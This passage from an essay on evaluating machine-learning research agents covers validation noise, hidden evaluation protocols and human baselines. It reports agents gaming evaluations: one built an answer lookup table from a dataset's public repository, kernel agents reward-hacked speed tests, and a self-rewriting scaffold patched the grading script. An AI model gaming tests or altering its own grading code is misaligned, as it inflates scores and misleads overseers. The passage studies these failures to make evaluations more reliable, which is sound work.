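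Even rare bugs in evaluation code can ruin a search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw evaluation code that gave a perfect validation score regardless of the data split, after which the search made no further progress. A greedy search would keep extending such a program and then submit it. If 1% of candidates have a bug like this, the chance that at least one has appeared is 18% after 20 candidates and 63% after 100. A longer search is therefore more likely to end with a worthless submission, which is one way test scores can fall over time.

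A misread score has the same effect. Many scaffolds use a language model to find the score in a program's printed output, as Toledo and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

Comparing validation and test scores doesn't always reveal gaming, because a shortcut can raise both. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine learning research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. When they read the code, they found that five of the 11 depended on contaminated data or other unfair advantages. On a task about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the dataset's public repository and built a lookup table of the answers. The agent scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78.

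Bugs can be hard to tell apart from gaming. A program that trains on its validation rows by accident may look the same as one written to do so deliberately, unless the shortcut appears in the model's notes.

### How much AIDE-style agents lose

Toledo and colleagues measured the cost of imperfect scores by giving their agents access to the test scores. They ran the experiment on MLE-bench Lite with DeepSeek R1 as the backbone model and compared three setups:

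- The agent uses validation scores both to guide the search and to choose the submission, as usual.
- The agent searches with validation scores, but an oracle chooses the submission by test score.
- The agent uses test scores for both.

Switching from the first setup to the second raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. This is more than the 5.7 points the same researchers gained from better operators.

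Using test scores throughout raised the medal rate by 9.4 points for Monte Carlo tree search and 12.4 for evolutionary search, and using them only to choose the final submission was enough to get the whole gain. The greedy agents gained more, 15.0 points with the new operators and 16.6 with AIDE's, and the final choice accounted for just over 60% of their gain. This makes sense because a greedy search puts all its effort into the candidate with the best score, so one misleading score can misdirect it more easily than a search that spreads its effort.

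No real selection rule could recover all of the 9 to 13 points, because part of the oracle's advantage is luck on the test data. The test set is finite too, so an attempt with dozens of candidates has many chances to cross a medal threshold by luck, and the oracle always selects a candidate that does.

In a second test, Toledo and colleagues took the three candidates with the best validation scores and counted whichever had the best test score. This alone improved performance by about 10%, which suggests that some of the missing points could be recovered by choosing better among the top few candidates. This is still oracle selection, but the validation scores were good enough to produce a useful shortlist.

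Toledo and colleagues also tracked AIDE over 24 hours, with 20 runs per task. Its medal rate kept rising when judged by validation scores, but its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. They interpreted this as overfitting, and several of them then tested that explanation in the work on AIRA2.

### AIRA2's evaluation protocol

Hambardzumyan and colleagues took the scoring away from the agent. Their protocol, which they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works as follows.

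1. Before the search starts, split the labelled data at random into three parts: 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Use the same split for every candidate and every run.
2. Give the agent the answers for the training part only.
3. When a worker hands in a candidate, run it in a separate container, calculate its score on the search part, and return only the score to the agent.
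4. Use these scores to choose which candidates to extend.
5. When time runs out, submit the candidate with the best score on the final part, which has played no role in the search.

The fixed split makes scores comparable, so a candidate can't win by drawing an easy validation set. Hiding the answers and scoring outside the agent's control remove many opportunities for bugs and gaming. The separate data in step 5 protects the final choice from overfitting to the search data.

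Holding out data leaves the agent less to train on, and AIRA2 submits its model without retraining it on the other 20%. Someone also has to prepare the split for each task, and a random split can be the wrong choice, as in the Reddit moderation task, where the test data contained new rules.

### What the protocol added

To measure the effect, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran a version of AIRA2 whose agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. These are the mean percentile ranks on 30 MLE-bench tasks.

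| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, somewhat smaller than those in its results table, and doesn't explain the difference. By either count, the protocol raised scores more than replacing single-prompt operators with agents, which added at most 5.5 points. Each figure in the table has a standard error of about 3.5 to 4.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the protocol's gains. Without the protocol, the agent gained nothing from the last 48 hours.

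The submission chosen with the protocol ranked about 4 percentile points below the oracle's choice at 24 hours and slightly less than 4 points below it at 72 hours. Some of this remaining gap is due to luck on the test set, which no selection rule can predict.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the decline in earlier agents came mostly from noisy and inconsistent evaluation, not from overfitting. AIRA2's test performance kept improving for 72 hours. If it had overfitted to its search data, choosing the submission by its score on that data should have given worse and worse results as the search went on. Choosing by that score was also almost as good as choosing by the score on the untouched final data.

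This is good evidence that AIRA2 overfitted very little. It's weaker evidence about earlier agents, which could see the answers in their own validation data and so could fit those rows directly, for example by tuning the weights of an ensemble on them. AIRA2's workers received only one number per candidate, so the protocol may have prevented overfitting that did affect earlier agents. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that overfitting could become a problem with more compute.

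Most of the difference was already there after three hours, when the search had had little time to overfit, which fits their explanation. But the protocol may also have given the agent time to test more ideas, because a fixed split needs only one training run per idea. Agents that validate their own work often use five-fold cross-validation, which trains a model five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the data for scoring. The experiment changed the split, the visibility of the answers, the scoring and the final choice together, so it can't separate their effects.

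### Independent attempts are harder to choose between

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov et al.) reports both self-selected and oracle results for the search strategies it compares. The table gives mean percentile ranks on 29 tasks after 24 hours with GLM 5.2.

| Method | Self-selected | Oracle | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena (one long session) | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
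| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-N (independent sessions) | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Malena's 5.1-point lead over Best-of-N almost vanishes under oracle selection. Best-of-N's independent sessions produced some candidates about as good as Malena's, but the scaffold often failed to pick them. Oracle selection may overstate Best-of-N's performance a little, since a more varied pool offers more chances of a lucky test score. Even so, Malena's advantage seems to come more from choosing better among candidates than from building better models.

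Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from how the sessions validate their work. A single long session can score all its candidates on the same split, but each independent session designs its own, so the scaffold compares scores that aren't on a common scale. If they are right, the gap should grow with the number of validation methods in the pool, not with the number of candidates, but they didn't test this.

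AIRA2 compared workers that shared a population with workers that always started from scratch. Both versions used the same hidden data for scoring, so incomparable scores can't explain the 7.8-point difference at 24 hours. Building on earlier candidates appears to have produced better models in that experiment.

Brilliantov and colleagues then tried three ways to reduce the gap for independent sessions, with 12 hours per attempt:

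| Version | Self-selected | Oracle | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Stricter advice on validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Hidden validation data | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Shared starting program and validation split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

Starting every session from the same simple program gave the smallest selection gap but also the worst submissions. It lowered the oracle result by almost five points, probably because the candidates were less varied. A small gap is not a goal in itself, since an agent that produces only one candidate has a gap of zero however bad that candidate is.

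Hidden validation data helped much less here than in AIRA2. The differences in self-selected results are all small enough to be due to chance, so this test can't rule out a modest benefit. Independent sessions also need comparable scores only at the end, whereas AIRA2 uses them throughout to decide what to extend, so a bad score can waste hours of work.

### When more candidates don't help

Running three Malena sessions in parallel raised the oracle percentile rank on 14 tasks from 69.3 to 71.8, but raised the percentile rank of the self-selected submission only from 66.5 to 67.8, so about half of the improvement was lost in the final choice. Both changes are within the margin of error, but the pattern is what one would expect from adding candidates without improving selection.

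Poor selection also explains most of the 22.4-point drop in medal rate when the three sessions could exchange messages. Under oracle selection, the drop was only 7.4 points, from 60.4% to 53.0%. The communicating sessions still produced many medal-winning candidates, but the scaffold submitted other candidates instead.

Selection can even change the order of complete scaffolds. These are the percentile ranks with GLM 5.2 on 30 tasks.

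| Scaffold | Self-selected | Oracle | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 69.7 | 71.6 | 1.8 |
| AiScientist | 61.4 | 62.4 | 1.0 |
| Arbor | 59.3 | 60.7 | 1.4 |
| MLEvolve | 54.3 | 64.9 | 10.6 |
| ScienceFlow | 47.6 | 58.7 | 11.2 |

MLEvolve ranks fourth when it chooses its own submissions and second when the oracle chooses. It submits the candidate with the best self-reported score, which a language model reads from the program's output, and doesn't recheck the leading candidates at the end. AiScientist requires its agent to compare the candidates before submitting. In one attempt, the agent compared two models, which had validation scores of 0.942 and 0.938, with a blend of the two, which scored 0.944, and chose the blend. The small gap between AiScientist's choices and the oracle's may partly reflect a smaller or less varied set of candidates, so it doesn't prove that this method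 of choosing is better.

The NatureBench results in the same study use oracle selection, because the best test score from any point in the attempt counts. The agents also see these scores while they work, which resembles the setup in which Toledo and colleagues used test scores throughout. Malena's 21.7% success rate with GLM 5.2 therefore does not estimate how often it would beat published results if it had to choose one submission without seeing the test scores.

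### Tasks with nearly exact scores

Scores are much less noisy for some engineering tasks, such as writing GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices. An agent can check a new kernel's output against a reference and time it repeatedly. If the noise is a tenth of the spread between candidates, choosing the best of eight by measured score loses 0.5% of the possible gain. For such tasks, self-selection and oracle selection give nearly the same result, so extra attempts help almost as much as the oracle formula predicts.

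But a precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with the agents from AIDE², the system that rewrote its own scaffold. The agents had 20 steps to speed up kernels from KernelBench, a collection of such tasks, and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then inserted the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network. They tested 38 combinations of kernel and training program and averaged the results over three runs.

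They counted a combination as *reward hacking* if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation but, in the training program, either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup. Reward hacking means that the agent improved the score without a matching improvement in what the score was supposed to measure.

| Agent | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 55% |
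| Scaffold from step 47 | 39% |
| Final scaffold | 32% |
| Weco AI's human-built product | 39% |

AIDE² never used this measure to choose between rewrites. The drop from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine of the 38 combinations, or roughly two standard errors if the combinations are independent. The final scaffold's advantage over the human-built product is only three combinations, which could easily be due to chance.

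The measure doesn't require intent to cheat, since an agent that honestly tunes a kernel for the test input may produce one that is slow on the inputs used in training. The rate also covers all 38 combinations, so an agent that never made a kernel faster would score 0%. To show that an agent has become more reliable and not just less successful, an evaluator should also report how much of the speedup remained in training.

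Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the drop. One possible cause is a reminder, added to every prompt for new code, that private data determines the grade and that robust solutions are preferable. Another rewrite was supposed to avoid lucky scores by penalising candidates far from the median of the leading group. The researchers replayed the attempts and found that this rule had never changed the agent's choice, because it kept all the candidates in the same order. Correcting every score by the same formula can make the winner's score more realistic, but it can't lead to a better choice unless the formula accounts for some scores being noisier than others.

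The final scaffold also patches a faulty scoring script for one of the tasks used to grade the agents. The script had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but it may have contributed to the rise in the agent's grade without making it better at research. This is a good reason to prevent agents from changing the code that grades them.

### Practical ways to choose better

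Testing the leading candidates again is the most direct way to reduce noise. With eight candidates and s = t = 1, scoring each one on four independent splits halves the noise and raises the winner's expected true lead from 1.01 to 1.27. But the extra runs take time that the agent could spend on new candidates. The table compares three ways to use 32 equally long runs, again with s = 1.

| Use of 32 runs | True lead, t = 1 | True lead, t = 2 | True lead, t = 3 |
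|---|---|---|---|
| 32 candidates, scored once | 1.46 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 16 candidates, scored twice | 1.44 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 8 candidates, scored four times | 1.27 | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Repeating every evaluation is worthwhile only when the noise is larger than the differences between candidates. That is likely late in an attempt, when most candidates are small variations on the same program. It usually takes less compute to score every candidate once and then repeat the evaluation for the top three to five. The repeats should use new splits where possible, because a new random seed on the same rows averages out only the variation from training. Repeats don't help with a bug that gives every split a perfect score, so the agent or evaluator should also read the code of any candidate whose score jumps without an obvious reason.

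A final selection set protects against overfitting, but it must be large enough to be useful. A tenth of the 2,029 comments in the Reddit task is 203 rows. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 203 rows has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Comparing candidates on the same rows cancels some of this noise, but not enough to reliably detect small differences. In AIRA2, the separate selection set made little difference to the final choice. On a small dataset, it may therefore be better to use those rows for training or to make the search scores less noisy, provided the agent can't see the answers.

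The agent can also average the predictions of several good candidates instead of choosing one. The log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the candidates' average log loss. If two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct answer, their losses are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. The averaged probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. The same is true of squared error, but not always of accuracy or AUC. Averaging works best when the candidates are similarly good and make different mistakes. Equal weights are a sensible default, because tuning the weights on the validation data gives the agent another opportunity to overfit.

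## Establishing what the human score represents

People's results vary as much as agents' do, so "the human score" on a task can mean several things. In this invented example, eight engineers score 30, 42, 48, 55, 58, 63, 71 and 85 out of 100 on the same task, and an agent scores 65.

| Human score | Value | Does the agent beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attempt | 56.5 | yes |
| Expected best of three attempts | 72.2 | no |
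| Best of all eight | 85 | no |

The second row uses the same expected best-of-k formula as the earlier calculations for agents. The agent beats six of the eight engineers but loses to the best of a typical group of three. To interpret a comparison, a reader therefore needs to know who took part, how long they worked, and which of their results became the baseline.

### Experts working against the clock

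RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR released in 2024, compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended tasks in machine learning research. One task is to speed up a GPU kernel, and another is to train GPT-2, a small language model, to answer questions. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the experts as having the same time budget as the agents. Most of the tasks include a scoring function that measures performance exactly, according to *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), so agents have little of the uncertainty about validation scores that they face on Kaggle tasks.

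The experts in this baseline were selected before they started work. They came from companies such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and from universities such as Stanford and MIT. They were unusually strong researchers, so their average score is probably well above what most machine learning engineers would achieve.

Jiang and colleagues report that in METR's results, averaged over the seven tasks, AIDE with o1-preview overtook the experts within six hours, but the experts later caught up. They attribute the early lead to speed, since a language model writes code much faster than a person and can test more versions. They attribute the later slowdown to AIDE's greedy search. The agent did worse on tasks that had a lot of existing code or needed several steps for one improvement. On a task about solving programming problems in Rust, it tended to repeat small patches instead of trying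 a new strategy.

The agent's best result was on the kernel task, where it found a faster solution than any of nine experts did "within 64 hours". Jiang and colleagues don't specify whether the experts had 64 hours in total, or about seven hours each, or whether each of them had 64 hours. The agent's result would be far more impressive if each expert had 64 hours.

The same ambiguity affects the whole curve of human scores over time. Suppose experts score 0.60 on average after eight hours, with a standard deviation of 0.20. An evaluator who has four such attempts can report the best as the result of 32 hours of human work. That result would average about 0.81 (0.60 + 1.03 × 0.20), so the human curve would rise steeply between eight and 32 hours even though nobody worked for longer than eight. A curve that follows individual people for 32 hours would instead measure how much they improve with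 more time.

The account by Jiang and colleagues supports the claim that the agent led at first and lost its lead later. It doesn't establish which kind of curve METR drew for the experts, how METR divided the agent's hours into attempts, or how large the agent's early lead was. It also doesn't show that an individual expert makes better use of extra hours than an agent does. Agents and human experts have both changed since 2024, when o1-preview was one of the strongest models available.

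### What a Kaggle medal compares an agent with

A Kaggle leaderboard ranks the results of many teams, each of which may have tried many solutions. A team that used all five daily submissions throughout a three-month contest would receive about 450 scores on test data that it couldn't see. Its place on the leaderboard would therefore already be the outcome of a long search with outside feedback. The teams also had good reason to try hard, because the 75 competitions in MLE-bench offered an average of about $26,000 each in prizes.

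Awarding medals adds a second round of selection, this time among teams. Medals go to the top 10% of teams in a large contest and the top 40% in a small one. In a contest with 1,000 teams, a random sample would need seven teams to have a better-than-even chance of including a medallist, and almost 60 to have the same chance of including a gold medallist.

A team picked at random would win a medal in 10% to 40% of contests, depending on the size of the contest. O1-preview's medal rate of 16.9% was within that range, but Chan and colleagues found that it beat the median in only 29.4% of attempts, while a random team would do so half the time. One reason for this gap is the agent's invalid submissions, since teams without a valid submission don't appear on a leaderboard.

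The 70% medal rates that developers now report are well above what a random team would achieve. They have no direct human equivalent, though, because each contest had a different set of teams and nobody entered all 75. Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had won medals in 75 or more competitions. Those people chose which contests to enter and spent years on them, often in teams.

Chan and colleagues also point out that Kaggle's Grandmaster title requires five gold medals, whereas o1-preview averaged seven across the benchmark. This doesn't show that the agent outperformed a Grandmaster, because it had 75 chances and its golds came in old contests, some of which never awarded medals. The title depends on how many golds a person wins, regardless of how many contests they enter, so it can't be used to judge a success rate.

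The bottom half of a leaderboard is a weak baseline because anyone can enter, and some teams submit once and never return. Beating half the entries is therefore much easier than beating half the people who worked seriously on the problem.

### Newer tools and remembered solutions

An agent that enters an old contest can use methods that didn't exist when the humans competed. For example, the 50 teams in the 2012 contest to detect insults had no access to the pretrained language models that an agent can now download in minutes. A gold medal there shows that the agent can apply modern tools, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do against 50 teams today.

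Rebuilt test sets also make leaderboard positions less exact. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem on their 16 tabular tasks by submitting AIDE's predictions to Kaggle in February 2024, so Kaggle graded the agent on the same hidden data as the humans. AIDE beat between 13% and 92% of entrants, depending on the contest. But Kaggle doesn't accept late submissions for every contest, and submitting late doesn't correct for methods developed after the contest ended.

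The third advantage is that a language model may have seen winning solutions in training, since many are public. Chan and colleagues run a plagiarism detector that compares the agent's code with the 50 leading public notebooks for each competition, and they disqualify an attempt if the similarity exceeds 60%. This catches copied code but wouldn't catch an agent that remembers which kind of model won and writes its own version.

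Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of memorization by checking whether AIDE did better on older competitions, which were more likely to be in the training data, and found no significant relationship. This is weak evidence against memorization, because older competitions differ from newer ones in other ways, including the quality of the original competition and how much modern tools help. Jiang and colleagues write that the only sure way to rule out contamination is to enter the agent in live competitions. That would also solve the problems of newer tools and different test data, but the evaluator would have to wait months for a result.

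### The best of three PhDs

PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether agents can reproduce machine learning research. In each of its 20 tasks, the agent reads a paper from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and writes code to repeat the experiments without looking at the authors' code. OpenAI and the papers' authors broke the 20 replications down into a total of 8,316 small requirements, weighted by importance. A language model checks which ones a submission meets, and the score is the weighted share of requirements met.

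For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, and who had passed a CV screen and a technical test. The study used four papers, with three independent attempts at each. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks on the papers they felt most confident about. After the first week, Starace and colleagues graded the attempts and continued only the best one for each paper.

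PaperBench calls the best of three human attempts the "expert" score. On three of the papers, this score averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. These figures exclude the fourth paper because the human attempt ended at 24 hours. The o1 figure is a mean over three runs, so the comparison is between the best of three human scores, selected by the graders, and an average agent score.

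Some of the 14.8-point human lead must come from this selection. For a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If human attempts at the same paper had a standard deviation of 10 points, an average attempt would have scored about 33%, which is still ahead of o1. The standard deviation would have to be about 17 points for the lead to vanish. It is therefore plausible that even a typical participant among these PhDs outperformed o1, but the size of the lead is uncertain, and it rests on only three papers.

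Stopping the two weaker attempts after a week makes the later part of the human curve harder to interpret. In this invented example, three people work on one paper, and each cell gives a score.

| | After one week | After four weeks, if everyone continues |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 30 | 42 |
| Person B | 24 | 47 |
| Person C | 12 | 28 |
| Mean | 22 | 39 |
| Best of three | 30 | 47 |
| Only the first week's leader continues | 30 | 42 |

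The last row corresponds to the PaperBench design. Its final score is higher than the mean because A started well, but lower than the true best of three because B, who started slowly, would have overtaken A. Its increase of 12 points is smaller than the average person's 17, but with other numbers it could be larger, since someone who leads after a week may work faster and keep gaining more. The later curve therefore describes neither a typical person nor the best of three, and it is unknown whether its slope is too steep or too shallow.

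This affects the finding that drew the most interest, that humans overtook o1 after about 24 hours. O1 led in the first hours but made little progress after the first. The humans' slow start is probably real, since they had to read and understand the paper. But they worked part-time, so by the time they overtook o1, the human curve may have included only those who continued past the first week.

The hours are not quite comparable either. Time when a participant's machine ran experiments overnight counted as work, as it does for an agent, so 48 hours of human work can include many hours of sleep. The total is therefore a poor measure of human effort, though a reasonable one of access to a GPU.

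The agent's score also depended on its scaffold. Across all 20 papers, o1 scored 13.2% with a simple scaffold that let it stop early and 24.4% with one that kept it working for the full 12 hours. This 11-point difference is not much smaller than the human lead. A human baseline therefore compares people with only one particular version of an agent.

### People who use AI themselves

Starace and colleagues allowed participants to use assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. This is realistic, since most engineers now work that way, but it means the human score includes help from AI. As assistants improve, a baseline measured this way will rise even if people's own skills don't improve.

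In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the humans had the same model as the agent they were compared with. The benchmark tests whether AI can build AI agents for businesses. Each of its seven tasks begins with a vague request from a simulated customer, played by a language model that reveals details only when asked. The builder has to find out what the customer needs, write the agent and test it. A hidden set of cases then determines the score.

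Two people attempted each task, with a flexible four-hour limit. They could use Claude Code, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared them with the same model working alone in a scaffold the researchers had built, with a three-hour limit. The researchers publish both human attempts instead of only the better one.

| Task | Human attempts | Mean of three agent builds |
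|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for policy violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about sales data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Both attempts are reported, so readers can calculate whichever baseline they want. Averaged across tasks, the better human attempt scores 0.66 and the worse one 0.49. The agent averages 0.54, which is closer to the worse attempt, and it beats the better one only on slides. Counting only the better of the two attempts would have shown a human lead of 12 points instead of four.

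The four-point lead is too small to mean much. Based on the differences between the two attempts at each task, the human average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, without counting variation in the agent. The agent's average may also be too high. Srivastava and colleagues describe the three builds as "successful" in the text but only as "attempts" in the table, so they may have left out failed builds.

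This comparison roughly measures how much a person adds to Claude Opus 4.8, although the scaffolds also differed. People seem to help partly by asking questions. The human participants uncovered 83% of the customer's requirements, while Claude Opus 4.8 uncovered 59% and the stronger Claude Opus 5 uncovered 65%.

AppSci-Bench ranks models by a different measure, the reverse of best-of-k. For each test case, it takes the lowest score from three builds, then averages these scores over the cases. The best model scored 59.1%. The measure rewards consistency, which matters to a business that will build its agent only once. But it can't be compared with the human scores in the table, because the worst of three builds will nearly always look worse than an average human attempt.

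A person with an AI assistant can also be a very weak baseline. On the 16 tabular Kaggle tasks, Jiang and colleagues compared AIDE with an operator who used ChatGPT, both with GPT-4 Turbo. AIDE beat 51% of Kaggle entrants on average, and the operator beat 41%. But the operator stopped as soon as ChatGPT produced a valid submission, and submitted that. The 10-point difference is therefore between AIDE's search and a first working answer, and a person who had kept going might well have closed it.

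### Published code as the bar

FrontierCS 2 compares agents' code with code that researchers have already published, so it needs no human participants. Mang and colleagues took papers from 13 areas of computer science, including databases, security and machine learning, and deleted the part of each paper's code that implemented its main contribution. The agent gets the rest of the code and five hours to write a replacement that beats the original. All but one of the 48 tasks work this way.

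While it works, the agent can submit a patch whenever it likes and get a score on development data. This resembles a public Kaggle leaderboard and gives the agent more help than MLE-bench does. At the end, the agent must choose one patch, which the judge grades on separate cases. The agent can't download the authors' code, although a model may have seen it in training.

Researchers usually try many ideas and publish the one that worked, so the score of the authors' code is the best of an unknown number of attempts over an unknown number of months. In other ways, the score is easier to beat than that suggests. Researchers often write code to demonstrate an idea rather than to run as fast as possible, and the authors weren't competing under the benchmark's rules. The benchmark also specifies which part of the program to replace, so the agent doesn't have to find a promising research question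 first.

To pass, an agent must meet the threshold on every metric in every hidden test case. In a video generation task, the new code can take at most 0.96 times as long as the original, and three measures of image quality must stay within narrow limits. Even a good solution can fail under this rule. For example, a patch with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements would pass only 36% of the time.

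GPT-6 Astra came closest on the video task. Its code was faster than the authors' on every clip, and its videos were closer on average to those from a full, slow calculation, but it failed because two clips missed the limits on image quality. Across the benchmark, most runs with a higher combined score than the authors' code failed in some respect, and a few passed without a higher score. Whether an agent "beat the researchers" therefore depends on whether a reader uses the combined score or the pass/fail result.

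The best of the 12 agents in the paper, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of the tasks with one run per task, and there were 16 tasks that no agent passed. A pass means that the agent improved on published work, so the 58% isn't a percentage of human performance, and even a low pass rate can be impressive. The authors' code would fail the video task, because passing requires code that takes at most 0.96 times as long as theirs.

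Faisal (2026) reported on December 3, in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, that the leaderboard had since grown to 20 models. Claude Opus 5.5 still leads with 28 passes, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon with 26 each. With a single run per task, a lead of two passes could easily be due to chance.

A pass also doesn't show how much better the new code is. One task involves looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it was. Most agents passed, but Muse Wonder 1.0 shrank each lookup by 27%, far more than any other agent that passed. Mang and colleagues noticed this only when they read the code, because it didn't stand out in either the pass rate or the combined score.

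### What a pass/fail bar hides

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) measured how much information is lost by grading against a human bar in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. Their clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests where the aim is to score as high as possible. They graded the same runs in different ways and grouped the ten best models into tiers, starting a new tier only when a model was significantly worse than the leader of the tier above.

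The contest scores separated the ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues recorded only whether each run reached the median human contestant's score, all ten models fell into one tier, and five of them reached that score in 39 of the 40 contests. Almost all of the difference between the models was above the human median.

A single threshold can distinguish only between models whose scores are near it, so raising it changes which models it fails to separate. When the threshold was the contest winner's score, the newer models separated into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest.

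Dong and colleagues therefore propose a score that keeps rising above the human level. If J is the agent's result, B a low baseline and H the human reference, then for quantities such as speed or contest points

score = log(J/B) / log(H/B),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Suppose the baseline is 1,000 points and the human reference is 2,000. An agent with 2,000 points scores 1, one with 4,000 scores 2, and one with 8,000 or more scores 3. Pass/fail grading would treat all of them the same. The upper limit prevents one task with a weak human reference from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, this score restored the three tiers.

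A graded score doesn't always separate agents better than a medal threshold. On MLE-bench, whether an agent won a medal separated the top ten agents into four tiers, while a similar graded score produced only three because a few tasks with extreme values added noise. Only 10.8% of the runs in that analysis beat the gold-medal score, so most agents still had room to improve on the medal measure. The analysis covers 27 agents. Medals will become less informative as more agents win them on nearly every task they can solve.

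The human score also affects how much extra attempts appear to help. The table shows a hypothetical agent's chance of reaching various human scores with one attempt and with the best of four, selected by test score. The agent's scores on the task are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Human score used as the bar | One attempt | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | almost 100% |
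| 70 | 50% | 94% |
| 80 | 16% | 50% |
| 90 | 2% | 9% |

The three extra attempts raise the agent's expected best score from 70 to about 80 in every row. They seem useless when the bar is a typical engineer's score of 50, but they triple the success rate when the bar is 80, the best score among several engineers.

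## Judging whether the comparison is fair

Suppose that an agent and a group of engineers are equally good at a task, so that every attempt on either side is a draw from the same distribution of scores. The agent makes k attempts and the engineers make m. Each of the k + m attempts is equally likely to be the best one, so the chance that the best attempt belongs to the agent is

k / (k + m).

If the agent gets eight attempts and an engineer gets one, the agent's best result wins 89% of the time, even though the agent is no better than the engineer on a single attempt. The agent's chance drops to 73% against the best result from three engineers, and to 50% against the best from eight. These figures hold for any shape of score distribution, as long as the attempts are independent and ties are rare.

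Extra attempts can also hide an agent's weakness. Suppose the agent's and engineers' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the agent's mean is one standard deviation lower. Its expected best score from eight attempts is 1.42 standard deviations above its own mean, which is 0.42 above the engineers' mean. The table gives the agent's chance of winning.

| Agent's attempts | Equally good agent against one engineer | Equally good agent against the best of three | Agent one standard deviation worse, against one engineer |
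|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 24% |
| 2 | 67% | 40% | 37% |
| 4 | 80% | 57% | 51% |
| 8 | 89% | 73% | 64% |

These figures assume oracle selection, which always picks the best attempt. If the agent has to choose by a validation score that varies as much from noise as from real differences in quality, the 89% falls to about 78%.

### Why an agent might get more attempts

A user who wants one good model can run eight copies of an agent at once on spare machines and keep the best result, so the score of a single attempt understates what that user would get.

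joelbkr defends this view most directly in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, an essay by METR staff. It proposes letting an agent work until its score stops rising or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would for the same task. On many benchmarks, runs end far earlier. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning tasks, a person would probably need a few hours per task, and that time would be worth hundreds of dollars, while agents spend a few dollars at most. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours on one GPU to improve a language model, but several models from Anthropic and OpenAI stopped after two to four hours on average.

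joelbkr also points out that the line between one attempt and several is partly arbitrary. On RE-Bench, a single attempt typically levels off, but the best of many attempts kept improving as their number grew. A scaffold could run those attempts one after another and return the best, and an evaluator would then count the whole series as a single attempt.

The strongest reply is that combining several attempts into one depends on seeing the real score. RE-Bench agents usually can see it, so they lose no score when choosing among attempts. On a Kaggle task, the scaffold has to choose by validation score and loses the selection gap. The combined attempt also uses as many resources as all its parts together. The argument is therefore a good reason to count resources instead of attempts, but it doesn't justify giving an agent extra attempts without counting the resources they use.

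Equal total hours are a more natural limit. Suppose the agent and an engineer each get eight hours. If the agent stops improving after an hour, it does better with eight separate one-hour attempts, while the engineer does better with one long attempt because starting again would discard useful work. Letting each side divide its hours in the most productive way seems fair to someone who pays by the hour.

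However, the evaluator should decide in advance how to divide the time budget into attempts. An evaluator who tries eight one-hour attempts, four two-hour attempts and two four-hour attempts, and then reports whichever division got the best test score, has used the hidden answers to choose the set-up.

### Why a best-of-k score can mislead

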